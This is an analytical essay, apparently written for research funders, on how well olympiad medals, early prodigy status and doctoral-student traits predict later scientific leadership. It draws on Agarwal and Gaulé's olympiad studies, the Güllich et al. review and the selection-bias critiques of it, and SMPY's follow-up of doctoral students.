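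Agarwal and Gaule's best-known result is that an IMO gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. The comparison leaves out most gold medallists, because it includes only the 145 who earned a mathematics doctorate. It compares them with the 9,049 people who earned doctorates at the ten leading departments between 1990 and 2010.

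The working paper's estimates imply that about 3.4% of the 145 olympiad medallists, or five people, won a Fields Medal. A rate fifty times lower among the 9,049 would be about six people. The fiftyfold ratio therefore depends on around 11 winners. It would have been 60 with one more winner among the olympiad medallists, or 40 with one fewer.

The fifty-fold comparison leaves out more than half of the sample's 371 gold medallists because they had no mathematics doctorate from those years. If all 371 are counted, the lift over people with elite doctorates is nearer 20-fold than 50-fold. This lower figure is more relevant to anyone picking people at 18, while the fifty-fold figure suits a funder choosing among new doctors of mathematics, who already knows which medallists stayed in the subject.

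Fields Medals are also so rare that no marker could have a high hit rate for them. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four every four years, an average of one a year. The contests of 1981 to 2000 produced about 19 gold medallists a year, so even if gold medallists had won every Fields Medal, only about one in 19 could have won one. With about 50 golds a year today, at most about one in 50 could.

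Talks at the International Congress are more common and give a more reliable comparison. About 8% of the gold medallists with doctorates had given one, compared with 0.4% of everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate in those years, or about 20 times the rate. The medallists also wrote more papers, but by a much smaller margin. Agarwal and Gaule infer that talent may matter more for exceptional research than for routine research. The medallists' lead was nearly as large when they were compared with people who had graduated from the same department in the same year, so departmental prestige does not explain it.

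### Whether the medal itself helps

A gold medal looks much better on a CV than a silver, even though one point may separate them. To test whether that prestige helped contestants' careers, Agarwal and Gaulé studied those who scored within about nine points of each medal threshold. They allowed for the tendency of higher scorers to do better, and looked for a jump in outcomes at the threshold.

The economists found that reaching the higher medal had almost no effect. It raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly lie between a fall of about 4 points and a rise of about 6. Roughly 28% of the people in the comparison earned doctorates. The estimates for papers and citations were also close to zero. These results make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The economists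 also pooled the gold, silver and bronze thresholds to get a bigger sample, so they might have missed a benefit that only gold brings. The result surprised Chen, who knows how contestants regard these medals.

A second test used the honourable mention, which goes to contestants who win no medal but solve one problem perfectly. The IMO introduced it in 1988, so earlier contestants who had done the same received nothing. Agarwal and Gaulé found that such contestants did no better, relative to others without medals, once the award existed. All four estimates were slightly negative.

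Scores also predicted careers among people with the same medal. Among gold medallists, each extra point was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and about 9% more papers. Both increases are more than three times as large as those for contestants in general. All gold medallists could list "IMO gold" on an application, so the medal cannot explain the differences between them. A funder who has the scores should therefore use them, especially for the top contestants.

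### Equal scores, unequal careers

Contestants from low-income countries scored about three points higher on average than contestants from rich ones, but fewer of them became mathematicians. Among rich-country contestants, 26% earned a mathematics doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn one than rich-country contestants with the same score, a gap similar to that predicted by a difference of about 14 points at the IMO. People from low-income countries also wrote about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule reported these gaps as 34% and 56% because they read the coefficients of a regression on logarithms directly as percentages, which exaggerates large gaps.

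The available evidence suggests that contestants from low-income countries had less coaching than others. They were 16 percentage points less likely to have competed more than once, and repeat contestants have been through more training camps. This counts against the explanation that pupils in poor countries trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflected less ability. Another possible explanation is that more of these pupils entered olympiads to get into a good university or a well-paid job, and had never planned to do research.

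Weak universities at home probably explain part of the gap. Contestants from low-income countries were about as likely as those from rich countries to take a doctorate abroad, and nearly all the gap came from their taking fewer doctorates at home. Adjusting for how much mathematics each country publishes narrowed the gap from 15 to 11 percentage points. Contestants from low-income and rich countries who competed in the same year and took doctorates at the same university showed no clear difference in output, although the numbers were small. The overall gap in doctorates was smaller for people who competed in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but it did not shrink among gold medallists.

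The medallists who left mathematics do not seem to have gone on to other prominent work. Those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were about nine percentage points more likely than rich-country medallists to have no online profile. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had published at the rich-country rate, contestants overall would have produced about 10% more papers and received about 17% more citations.

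A medal's hit rate is therefore higher among people who can reach a strong department than among those who cannot, just as a test score in the top 1% was followed by a doctorate more often among the women in SMPY than among those in Terman's study. A funder might raise the hit rate of the people it picks by paying for their travel and study. Agarwal and colleagues cite separate research which found that medallists who moved to the United States were more productive, and that lack of money kept many from studying where they wanted. But people who manage to emigrate may differ in other ways too, so the first finding does not prove that moving made them more productive.

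### Five olympiads compared

In their 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal and colleagues studied the physics, chemistry, informatics (programming) and biology olympiads as well as the mathematics one. They listed 37,244 people who had competed in the five contests by 2022 and matched them to their list of prize winners from 2010 to 2023. They also searched online for the top 100 scorers in each contest in 2000 and found that 58% of these 500 people had doctorates, compared with about 1% of Americans.

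| Olympiad | First held | Top 100 of 2000 with a doctorate | Major prizes won by former contestants | Gold medallists' lift over alumni of ten leading universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1959 | 65% | about 88 | 70 |
| Informatics | 1989 | 46% | 10 | 17 |
| Physics | 1967 | 66% | 9 | no clear difference |
| Chemistry | 1968 | 66% | 1 | no clear difference |
| Biology | 1990 | 48% | 0 | no clear difference |

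Physics and chemistry medallists became scientists as often as mathematics medallists did, but hardly any of them won prizes. A funder would therefore rank the three contests equally on doctorates but put mathematics far ahead on prizes.

Within mathematics, the hit rate differs greatly by medal colour, falling from one in 56 for gold to about one in 150 for silver. The rate for gold medallists is 70 times that of the university alumni, compared with 24 times for silver and 9 times for bronze. Given the tests at the medal thresholds, these differences probably reflect the people themselves rather than any advantage from the medal.

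The 2025 version of the paper gives higher figures than the draft. Agarwal and colleagues now put the hit rate for IMO gold medallists at 3 in 100, which is 60 times the rate for alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), up from 40 times in the draft. They also report that medallists from the five contests win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of top university graduates. The draft gave a share of 5% for all contestants and put the medallists' rate at 10 times that of the graduates.

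Counting fewer prizes could explain the larger share of prizes but not the higher hit rate, because the same people cannot win more often when fewer prizes count. The economists must also have changed the prizes, years or medallists in some other way. The two versions imply nearly the same rate for MIT alumni, about one in 2,240 in the earlier and one in 2,000 in the later, so most of the change is in the medallists' rate. A fair summary of the hit rate for an IMO gold is roughly 2% to 3%.

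### Most prize winners never competed

A hit rate of 2% to 3% is exceptionally high for outcomes this rare, but it applies to very few people. If about 500 people won IMO golds between 1980 and 2003, the period the draft used for its rates, one in 56 is only around nine prize winners. The ten leading universities had 813,481 undergraduate alumni in the study, who won at one-seventieth of the medallists' rate but included about 196 winners, more than 20 times as many. A committee that funded only gold medallists would have picked future prize winners at a far higher rate than one that funded every student at these universities, but it would have missed nearly all of them.

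IMO contestants won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes in the 2024 draft, but they have won a much larger share of recent Fields Medals. Former IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, and 12 of those 14 people had won IMO gold. Two of the four winners in 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, were also IMO gold medallists, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). The other two, John Pardon and Hong Wang, had not competed at the IMO.

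Age explains much of the gap between 12.6% and one half, because many winners of lifetime awards left school before their countries joined the IMO. Britain and France joined in 1967, the United States in 1974 and China in 1985. Fields medallists are young enough to have had a real chance to compete. As the generations who could compete grow older, former IMO contestants should make up a larger share of the winners of the other mathematics prizes.

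It may never reach half, because the Fields Medal favours the kind of person who does well in school contests. The medal goes to mathematicians under 40, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal* (2026). Someone who turned to mathematics at 25, or whose best work took two decades, has little chance of winning it but can win other prizes. Agarwal and colleagues mention this bias as a reason to look beyond the Fields Medal.

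Team size also limits coverage. China sent at most six pupils a year and won 54 of the golds in Agarwal and Gaulé's sample. The pupil who came seventh in China's selection would very likely have won a medal too, but does not appear in any of these figures.

### How far to trust the prize counts

With only nine winners, luck matters a great deal. If we treat past gold medallists as a sample for forecasting future ones, nine or ten winners are compatible with a true rate from about one in 30 to one in 120. The rates in the draft and the 2025 version both fall inside that range. The advantage over ordinary graduates is far too large to be luck, but the difference between a lift of 40 and a lift of 60 is not reliable.

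Prizes from 2010 to 2023 also cover only part of a career. A contestant from 2003 was in their late thirties at the end of that period and may still win one at 60, so the share of medallists who eventually win a major prize should be higher than one in 56. The university group includes students who enrolled as late as 2009. They have had even less time to win, which may inflate the medallists' lift by as much as a fifth.

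The economists chose prizes partly by how many people read about them on Wikipedia, and some fields have more prizes than others. Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious scientific prizes and found that mathematics, physics and the life sciences have many relative to their size, while computer science and engineering have few. Informatics medallists therefore have fewer prizes to win, and their lift of 17 may understate how good their research is. A shortage of prizes does not explain why biology medallists won none. Their youth may, because their contest began only in 1990, although the economists tried to allow for this by counting only early-career and mid-career awards in biology and computer science.

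Olympiads could also miss good researchers because their problems differ from research. Every problem has a known solution, and contestants have an average of 90 minutes for each, with no books and nobody to talk to. A researcher has to choose the question, often without knowing whether it has an answer, and may work on it for years with other people. Someone who is slow but good at finding new questions and working with others could do poorly at the IMO and still do very well in research. Agarwal and Gaule say that success in such contests is not necessary for success in mathematics.

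Many able pupils never have the chance to try. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Agarwal wrote in *The Economics of Talent* (2025), an issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, that about 90% of young people live in developing economies. In *Medal Factories*, Agarwal, Gaule and Lee found that population and income explain about half of the differences in countries' results, and that several countries in Africa and the Middle East do worse than expected from those two factors. Less than 10% of all IMO contestants have been women. Some pupils also dislike competing or prefer to spend their time on something else.

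Unequal access means that medals miss more able people, but a medal is no less informative about the person who holds it. A pupil who reaches the IMO from a country with no training camps has shown at least as much ability as one who had every advantage. A funder loses most by treating the lack of a medal as evidence of low ability, especially when the candidate comes from a country where few people have heard of the contest.

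### Why mathematics might predict best

Agarwal and colleagues offer three tentative explanations for mathematics' lead. The first is that success in laboratory science depends more on equipment, funding and luck, so talent at 18 counts for less. They doubt this because IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics contestants won in all fields combined. But the IMO is the oldest of the five contests and sends larger teams than some of the others, so comparing totals favours it, and the first explanation may still be partly right.

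The second is that mathematics problems test a kind of reasoning that is useful across the sciences. Chemistry and biology olympiads include laboratory work, and the biology theory paper has about 100 questions on topics from cell structure to ecology. A pupil can gain many points in these contests by learning a lot of material. The hardest IMO problems require only elementary mathematics but still separate the best contestants, and those problems predicted careers best.

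Their third explanation is the size of the pool. Mathematics contests need only pen and paper, have a long tradition and reach more pupils. In Brazil, about 18 million children take part in the mathematics olympiad for public schools. Winners from a very large pool tend to be more exceptional than winners from a small one, even if both contests are equally good tests. If this is the main reason, a chemistry olympiad with millions of entrants would produce more prize winners.

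The criterion may also favour mathematics. An IMO medallist who becomes a mathematician does work fairly close to the contest, in a field with many prizes for its size. This would explain the 12.6% of mathematics prizes, but not the 11 prizes in other fields. Existing data cannot separate these explanations. That would require following people who entered several olympiads and seeing which of their results were the best predictors.

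### Where medallists work now

Agarwal and Gaulé searched by hand for the current jobs of the 2,272 people who won IMO medals from 1981 to 2000. They found that 24% worked in university mathematics, 13% elsewhere in universities, 9% in information technology, 5% in finance and 4% in other industries. The remaining 46% had no online profile.

A much larger survey appeared in 2026, when Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, looked into about 18,000 people who had won medals in mathematics, informatics or physics over the previous 25 years. The newsletter writer xquant, who had earlier traced IMO gold medallists by hand, reports that Das used AI agents and did the search better "in every way". The Chinese news portal Sina gives the main results. *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the percentages cover only the people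 Das could trace. Excluding people without profiles from the older study makes the two roughly comparable.

| Work, as a share of medallists traced | IMO medallists of 1981–2000 | Mathematics, informatics and physics medallists of the past 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 67% | 36% |
| Software and technology | 17% | 22% |
| Finance | 8% | 12% (quantitative finance) |
| Founders of companies | not counted | 5% |

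Medallists may go into academia less often than they once did, but the table probably exaggerates any fall. Das included informatics medallists, many of whom were always likely to become programmers, and Das's group is younger. Academics are also easier to find online than others, and Agarwal and Gaulé say they probably missed many medallists in industry.

Most of the figures for the share of medallists who went on to win prizes come from earlier generations. If later medallists are less inclined to do research, or do it in companies that publish little, a smaller share of them will win prizes.

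Google employs 6% of the medallists traced in Das's survey, more than any other organisation. The trading firm Jane Street is third with 47 people, and OpenAI is fifth with 38. Anthropic has 15, and Cognition, a start-up that makes AI programming tools, has 8. In xquant's older survey of IMO gold medallists, OpenAI was already one of the top four employers and by far the youngest. Alex Wei, who ran the OpenAI project in which a language model reached the gold-medal standard on IMO problems, won a gold medal at the informatics olympiad.

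OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have hired 53 of the 18,000 medallists, or 0.3%, although some of those whom Das could not trace may work there too. Universities remain the largest destination, and MIT alone attracted 12% of the medallists traced. Medallists also follow particular researchers. After the computer scientist Kaiming He joined MIT in 2024, many Chinese medallists joined his laboratory, according to an analysis that xquant describes.

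## Whether early stars and adult leaders are different people

Most winners of major science prizes never competed in an olympiad, and most people with doctorates would have missed SMPY's strictest cutoff. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues more broadly that early stars and adult leaders are largely different people in every field studied. It also argues that the very best adults had been less impressive when young than those who ended up just below them. If this second claim is true of research, extreme early success should count slightly against a candidate.

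The review appeared on 18 December and attracted a lot of press. The newsletter The Common Reader, in a post titled *High performers are late bloomers*, welcomed it as validation of the idea that many top performers develop late. Before the end of the year, critics were arguing that the apparent penalty for early success could come from how people entered the samples.

### Three claims from 19 datasets

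Güllich, a sports scientist, and three co-authors combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, chess, classical music, science and other professions. They claim that few early stars become adult stars, and that few adult stars were early ones. Among adults near the top of a field, they claim, those at the very top had performed worse in youth than those just below them. They also claim that the best juniors had specialised early and practised one discipline intensively, while the best adults had practised several disciplines and progressed more slowly in their main one.

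The second claim compares the best adults with people who were almost as good, not with everyone else of the same age. Güllich and colleagues accept that many world-class adults were already better than most of their peers when young.

Most of the evidence comes from sport. In one comparison, 508 athletes who became world-class had performed worse in their early years than 420 who reached only national class. A much smaller comparison in chess covers 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three and nine who had ranked fourth to tenth. At their peak, the top-three players averaged 48 more points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, but at age 14 they had averaged 62 fewer. A player rated 62 points above an opponent should score about 59% against them.

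### What the data on scientists contain

Only one dataset, published by Gingras and Wallace in 2010, tracks the early research of future prize winners. It compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, using each person's citation ranking within their discipline over the 28 years before the award or nomination. Early in that period, the future laureates ranked lower than the nominees who never won. Güllich and colleagues used software to read the values off the 2010 study's graphs, and their own graph shows smoothed averages in arbitrary units. Their graph therefore shows which group ranked lower but can't be used to measure the gap.

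"Early" is also loosely defined, because it is counted back from the award. Someone who won at 60 enters the comparison at 32, so the data can't be used to test whether prodigies do badly.

The comparison may also mix generations. Nobel committees keep nominations secret for 50 years, so Gingras and Wallace could have known only the nominees from before about 1960. But 330 is close to the number of all physics and chemistry laureates up to 2007. Science grew enormously in between, and ranking near the top is harder in a field of many thousands than in one of a few hundred. Unless the rankings allowed for this, recent laureates would look like slower starters than nominees from 1920.

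The other comparison is between 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award who did not win a Nobel. The laureates were less likely to have had a scholarship as students, and they were older when they became full professors. Güllich and colleagues put the combined gap at 0.41 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen laureate would have made slower early progress than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 61% of the time.

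That modest difference is in recognition by institutions, not research quality. Generation may also matter, since the national award is probably the Leibniz Prize, which began in 1986, while the German data go back to 1945. Some of the laureates would have studied when scholarships were scarce or war had interrupted careers.

### How "90% different" is calculated

Güllich and colleagues report that early and later top performers are nearly 90% different people in sport, in chess, and between school and university. The figure for sport comes from a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies, with more than 50,000 athletes in total. If we treat junior selection as a marker, its hit rate is 18%, the share of international juniors who later competed internationally as seniors. Its coverage is 28%, the share of international seniors who had competed internationally as juniors.

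The review combines the two rates in one formula, where *p* is the hit rate and *r* is the coverage:

overlap = *p* / [1 + *p* × (1 − *r*) / *r*].

The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Suppose there are 1,000 international juniors and 180 of them reach the senior level. If those 180 make up 28% of the seniors, there are about 643 seniors, of whom 463 were never international juniors. That puts 1,463 people in at least one group and 180 in both, so the overlap is 12.3%. Güllich and colleagues give 13%, presumably because they used unrounded rates, and describe the other 87% as different people.

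The overlap would be only 64% even if every senior had been an international junior, because there are more juniors than seniors.

The problem is worse for the review's most dramatic figure, that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for salary are "99% different people". In a population of one million, 10,000 people would qualify as children and 50,000 as adults. Even if the forecast were perfect and every one of those children became a top earner, they would make up only 20% of the people in at least one group, and the groups would still be "80% different".

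If childhood scores were unrelated to salary, the overlap would be about 0.8%. The reported overlap of 1% is close to that, and it implies that only about 6% of the children became top earners, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The figure of 99% overstates the gap, but the link with salary is still weak in this comparison. We can infer little about research from this, because many of SMPY's ablest participants chose universities over better-paid work.

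We can do the same calculation for the review's other comparisons with salary, assuming that the groups are the sizes it gives.

| Early group | Later group | "Different people" | Greatest possible overlap | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | International seniors | 87–88% | 64% | 18% |
| Top 1% in childhood ability | Top 5% in salary | 99% | 20% | about 6% |
| Graduates of elite British schools (about 1% of people) | Top 5% in salary | 92% | 20% | about 44% |
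| Graduates of elite American universities (about 5% of people) | Top 5% in salary | 85% | 100% | about 26% |

By this calculation, nearly half the graduates of the elite schools became top earners, yet the two groups are "92% different". A funder cannot judge how good a marker is from the percentage of different people, and needs the hit rate and the coverage separately.

### A 49-fold advantage in the same data

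Güllich and colleagues also report that, in seven samples covering 1.8 million people, international juniors had 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching international senior championships. Applying this ratio to the juniors' 18% hit rate gives other athletes a chance of about 0.44%, or one in 226, which makes the juniors about 41 times as likely to succeed.

High lift and low coverage go together here, as in the earlier model, because fewer than 1% of athletes compete internationally as juniors. The rest make up over 70% of the seniors. Güllich and colleagues explain this and say their findings do not contradict the advantage of early stars. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis nevertheless accused them of neglecting base rates, and readers who saw only the 90% figure could easily have missed the explanation.

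The evidence so far gives no reason to avoid early stars. In sport, they are much more likely than anyone else to become adult leaders, even though most of them don't.

### How selection can turn a correlation negative

The claim that future leaders had done worse when young is more controversial. *How to rise to the very top?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked whether the review was "conditioning on a collider", and added that short players seem to do well in American professional basketball. A *collider* is something that two other things both influence, as height and skill both influence whether a player becomes a professional. A short player must be extraordinarily skilled to get in, so height may appear useless or even harmful among professionals, although it greatly helps players become professionals.

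The epidemiologist Michel Nivard made this objection in a preprint, and Dimakis made it online. Nivard argues, in a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*, that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. This is *selection bias*, a misleading association caused by how people entered the sample.

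Downey's *Berkson Goes to College* gives an example from university admissions. Among all test takers, verbal and mathematics scores have a correlation of about 0.7. At an imaginary elite university where both scores average 700, a student who scored 750 on the verbal test probably scored below the university's average in mathematics. Admission has made the correlation negative among these students without changing anyone's ability.

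To see how this could happen with careers, imagine a million people who each have an early score and an adult score. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A researcher studies only the 10,000 people in the top 1% on the sum of the two scores. Most of them are not far above the cutoff, because higher totals are rarer. Since their totals are similar, the people in this sample with the best adult scores tend to have lower early scores.

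A large enough simulation would settle on these correlations:

| People in the sample | Correlation between early and adult scores |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.50 |
| Top 1% on adult score alone | +0.18 |
| Top 1% on adult score plus a quarter of early score | −0.29 |
| Top 1% on adult score plus early score | −0.55 |

Selecting the top 1% can hide the true relationship between early and adult success, even if early success has little influence on who gets in. If early success counts for about 8% as much as adult success, the correlation between them within the top 1% is zero, and any greater weight makes it negative.

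But in this model, selection can reverse the correlation only if it depends partly on early success. Selecting on adult score alone weakens the correlation through range restriction but leaves it positive, even with a stricter cutoff (0.15 among the top 1 in 1,000 adults). At every level of adult performance, adults with higher scores still have higher expected early scores, so excluding lower-scoring adults cannot reverse the relationship.

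Selecting people on adult success alone can also distort the relationship between two causes of success. Suppose early talent and later effort are unrelated in the population, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with adult performance. Among the top 1% of adult performers, talent and effort will have a correlation of −0.29. A researcher who studied only these people might wrongly conclude that early talent reduces later effort.

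### Whether selection explains the review's result

Güllich and colleagues grouped people by adult achievement, comparing laureates with nominees and world-class with national-class athletes. If the simple model is right, selecting on adult achievement alone should have left a weak positive relationship between early and adult success. To explain the reversal, critics need a reason why early success also affected who was in the samples.

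At least two explanations are plausible, and neither requires early success to harm later work. A physicist with a brilliant early paper may receive Nobel nominations for decades, even if the later work is ordinary, while a late developer needs a major discovery to be nominated at all. In sport, early stars get coaching, money and squad places, which may keep them competing at national level when others of the same ability would have quit. The national-class group would then contain many former prodigies whose adult performance had levelled off.

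The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* provides more direct evidence. In its simulations and in data following chess players and athletes over time, selection made useful early predictors look weaker or even harmful. The size of the effect depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined elite performance. Selection is therefore a serious explanation in two of the review's main fields, but the preprint does not show how much of the difference among scientists comes from selection.

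The chess result could also be due to chance. If the true correlation were 0.18, a sample of 24 people would show a negative correlation about one time in five. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the athletics results, because each group had hundreds of people.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether their findings could be artefacts of range restriction or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again). They argued that neither explains a negative relationship between early and adult performance, or predictors that have opposite effects in juniors and adults. They are right that these artefacts would normally weaken a relationship without reversing it. But selection on both early and adult success can reverse it, and their answer does not address that.

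They have since responded to critics in two e-letters to Science, which are short comments that appear online with an article. They published "Associations and populations" in 2026 and had submitted "Target population, sampling, and relevant conclusions" by mid-March, according to the curriculum vitae of a co-author (Macnamara, 2026). The titles suggest that the dispute is partly about whether a result within the elite is interesting in itself, or only as evidence about how people become elite.

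Both sides could be right on that point. If laureates had lower early scores on average than nominees, that is true of those two groups whatever caused it. A prize committee could even use the difference to choose among nominees, if it were reliable. A funder choosing among 22-year-olds has a different problem, because most of them will never be nominated for a prize.

Studies that select young people by early performance and follow all of them, including the failures, are much more useful to that funder, because later success cannot affect who is in the sample. These studies have not found the penalty. Within SMPY's top 1%, higher scorers went on to earn more doctorates and patents, and among IMO gold medallists each extra point still predicted more papers. But the studies include few people of Nobel rank, so they could have missed a small reversal at the very top.

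### Breadth of early practice

The review also found that top performers tended to have broader backgrounds. World-class athletes had, on average, practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more disciplines than winners of national awards, and had more interests outside science, such as music, art and crafts. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen laureate would have a broader background than a randomly chosen national award winner about 66% of the time. The gaps were similar for athletes (0.51) and opera composers (0.39).

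The evidence on scientists is less about childhood than these comparisons suggest. One of its two sources compares the hobbies and other professions of 510 laureates with those of 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the American National Academy of Sciences. Laureates may have taken up some of these hobbies as adults, and biographers record laureates' hobbies more thoroughly than those of ordinary members. The other source is the German comparison, which may mix generations.

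Güllich and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and co-authors of "hot streaks", periods in which someone produces several unusually influential works close together. The study examined 20,040 scientists with at least 20 papers each and careers of ten years or more, and found that hot streaks tended to follow several years of work on varied topics. According to The Common Reader, the change from exploring to concentrating on one thing mattered, not the exploring alone. This could help a scientist decide what to do next, but because the evidence is about adult careers, it doesn't show what to look for in a teenager.

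Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations for the benefit of breadth, as hypotheses for future research. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. They may also learn how to learn, and bring ideas from one field to another. Or they may avoid burnout, injury and getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

Selection could also produce this pattern even if breadth doesn't help. Someone who reaches the top after dividing their time among three disciplines may have needed less practice because they had more talent. Among the elite, breadth would then be a sign of talent, and a less talented child who copied it might only lose practice time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow children who have similar early ability but differ in breadth, including those who never reach the top.

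### Choosing candidates below the very top

Güllich and colleagues conclude that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want to develop world-class adults. They suggest looking for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have practised several disciplines. But their own athletics figures support the opposite choice for a programme with few places. If it took 1,000 international juniors, about 180 would reach the senior level, compared with about four if it took 1,000 other athletes at random.

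Breadth could improve the second group's chances, but probably not enough to match early excellence. Suppose the gap of 0.51 standard deviations between world-class and national-class athletes also separated future stars from ordinary athletes. An athlete whose breadth was two standard deviations above the ordinary average would then have about 2.4 times the usual odds, which would raise the chance of success from 0.44% to roughly 1.1%, still far below 18%. Choosing athletes who were also well above average would help further, but the review does not show that the combination would beat early excellence.

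The advice makes more sense for a country that wants to develop as many of its future leaders as possible. More than 70% of international seniors had not been international juniors, so a system that dropped everyone except international juniors at 16 would lose most of its future international seniors. This figure does not depend on the disputed correlation. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, likewise accepts that early and adult elites overlap little, but warns that a negative correlation within an elite sample does not show that early success hurts.

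Research funders should leave a way in for people with no early distinction and judge them on what they have done since. The evidence for marking down a candidate because they were exceptional at 15 is much weaker. The laureates and nominees in the review had early records too similar to justify it, and the two groups also differed in too many other ways.

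## Doctoral students at leading science departments

Doctoral students have a longer record than people of 13 or 18. They have chosen a field, finished a first degree and usually tried some research. Those at the best departments have also passed several rounds of tough selection, so nearly all would stand out in the general population. A funder choosing among them needs to know what still separates those who go on to lead their fields from the rest.

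### Who became a leader

In 1992 SMPY's researchers surveyed 714 American students in the first or second year of a doctorate. The students were 24.5 years old on average, and all were in departments ranked in the top 15 in their subject, mostly in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Nearly half were women, because the programmes invited all their first- and second-year women and an equal number of men picked at random. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, looked up what the students had achieved by about age 50.

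To count as a leader in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), a person had to meet at least one of six criteria.

| Criterion | People who met it | Share of the 714 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 81 | 11.3% |
| At least 75 publications | 62 | 8.7% |
| At least $2.75 million in grants from the main US science and health agencies | 53 | 7.4% |
| At least 20 patents | 18 | 2.5% |
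| A senior government post | 14 | 2.0% |
| A senior executive post at one of the 500 largest US companies | 4 | 0.6% |

McCabe and colleagues also counted eight people with unusual careers, including an astronaut, as leaders. This brought the total to 152, or 21% of the students. Only 21 students, about 3%, met three criteria.

The 21% hit rate is the share of students who went on to very successful careers, and the criteria do not separate someone who wrote 75 sound papers from someone who changed a field. The study also gives no figure for coverage, because it included only students from leading departments and had no data on where other leaders had studied.

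The researchers used public records, so missing data are not much of a problem. They failed to trace only 24 people, whom they counted as non-leaders. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) covered only 525 of the same students at age 50.

### Interests, personality and working hours

The table gives the main differences between leaders and the other students, in standard deviations. A positive number means leaders scored higher, and brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

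| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score on the admissions test | (0.19) | (−0.03) |
| Verbal score on the admissions test | (0.15) | (0.16) |
| Interest in science and independent investigation | 0.30 | no clear difference |
| Value placed on discovering truth | 0.27 | no clear difference |
| Weekly hours of leisure as a student | −0.35 | (−0.14) |
| Weekly hours of study and research as a student | no clear difference | 0.42 |
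| Weekly hours they would work in an ideal job, asked in their mid-thirties | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weekly hours worked in their mid-thirties | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A difference of 0.3 does not help a funder much. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen leader would outscore a randomly chosen non-leader only 58% of the time. If a funder picked the top tenth of these students on such a measure, about 31% of those picked would become leaders, compared with 21% of all the students.

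The personality test asked students to tick which of 300 adjectives described them. Leaders of both sexes scored as more dominant and self-confident than the other students, and less inclined to belittle themselves. McCabe and colleagues describe the differences as small to medium, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They showed the results to the psychologist Robert Hogan, who doubted that these qualities were the main reason for the leaders' success but thought that lacking them might have held some of the others back.

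Some of these differences are probably flukes. The questionnaires produced about 130 comparisons for each sex, and six or seven would pass the usual significance threshold by chance alone. McCabe and colleagues therefore rely on the overall pattern rather than on any single result.

The largest gap is in working hours, but among men it appears too late to help a funder choose students. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4. Many future leaders probably held demanding university posts by then, so their long hours could be a result of early success as well as a cause of later success. As students, the male leaders had not spent clearly more time on study and research than other men, though they had taken about four hours less leisure a week. Female leaders had worked 58.4 hours a week as students, compared with 51.2 for other women.

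Combining several traits would predict leaders better than using one. With five unrelated traits, each 0.3 standard deviations higher among leaders, about 44% of the top tenth on the combined score would become leaders. That estimate is optimistic because real traits are correlated. Fellowship applicants would also have a strong reason to exaggerate their ambition, for example by claiming to love working weekends, whereas the students of 1992 received $15 whatever they answered.

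The hit rate was 26% for men and 16% for women. McCabe and colleagues connect this gap to the women's broader interests and the greater weight they gave to part-time work. They did not study outside obstacles or why people's priorities changed, so their data cannot show how much of the gap reflects free choice. They note that parenthood places heavier demands on women, and that in their mid-thirties 48% of the female leaders had children, compared with 64% of the male leaders.

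### Test scores and early research

The admissions test in the table is the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to select graduate students. Its general test covers verbal, quantitative and analytical reasoning, and separate subject tests cover fields such as biology or psychology. Leaders did not clearly differ from other students on any of the general scores.

This result is weak evidence on whether mathematical ability matters in research, because the test was far too easy for these students. Their average quantitative score was 742 out of 800, and about 30% of the men had full marks. According to McCabe and colleagues, even a perfect score puts someone only at the 92nd percentile of American test takers. The 1992 survey had no above-level test like the one SMPY used at age 13 and did not measure spatial ability.

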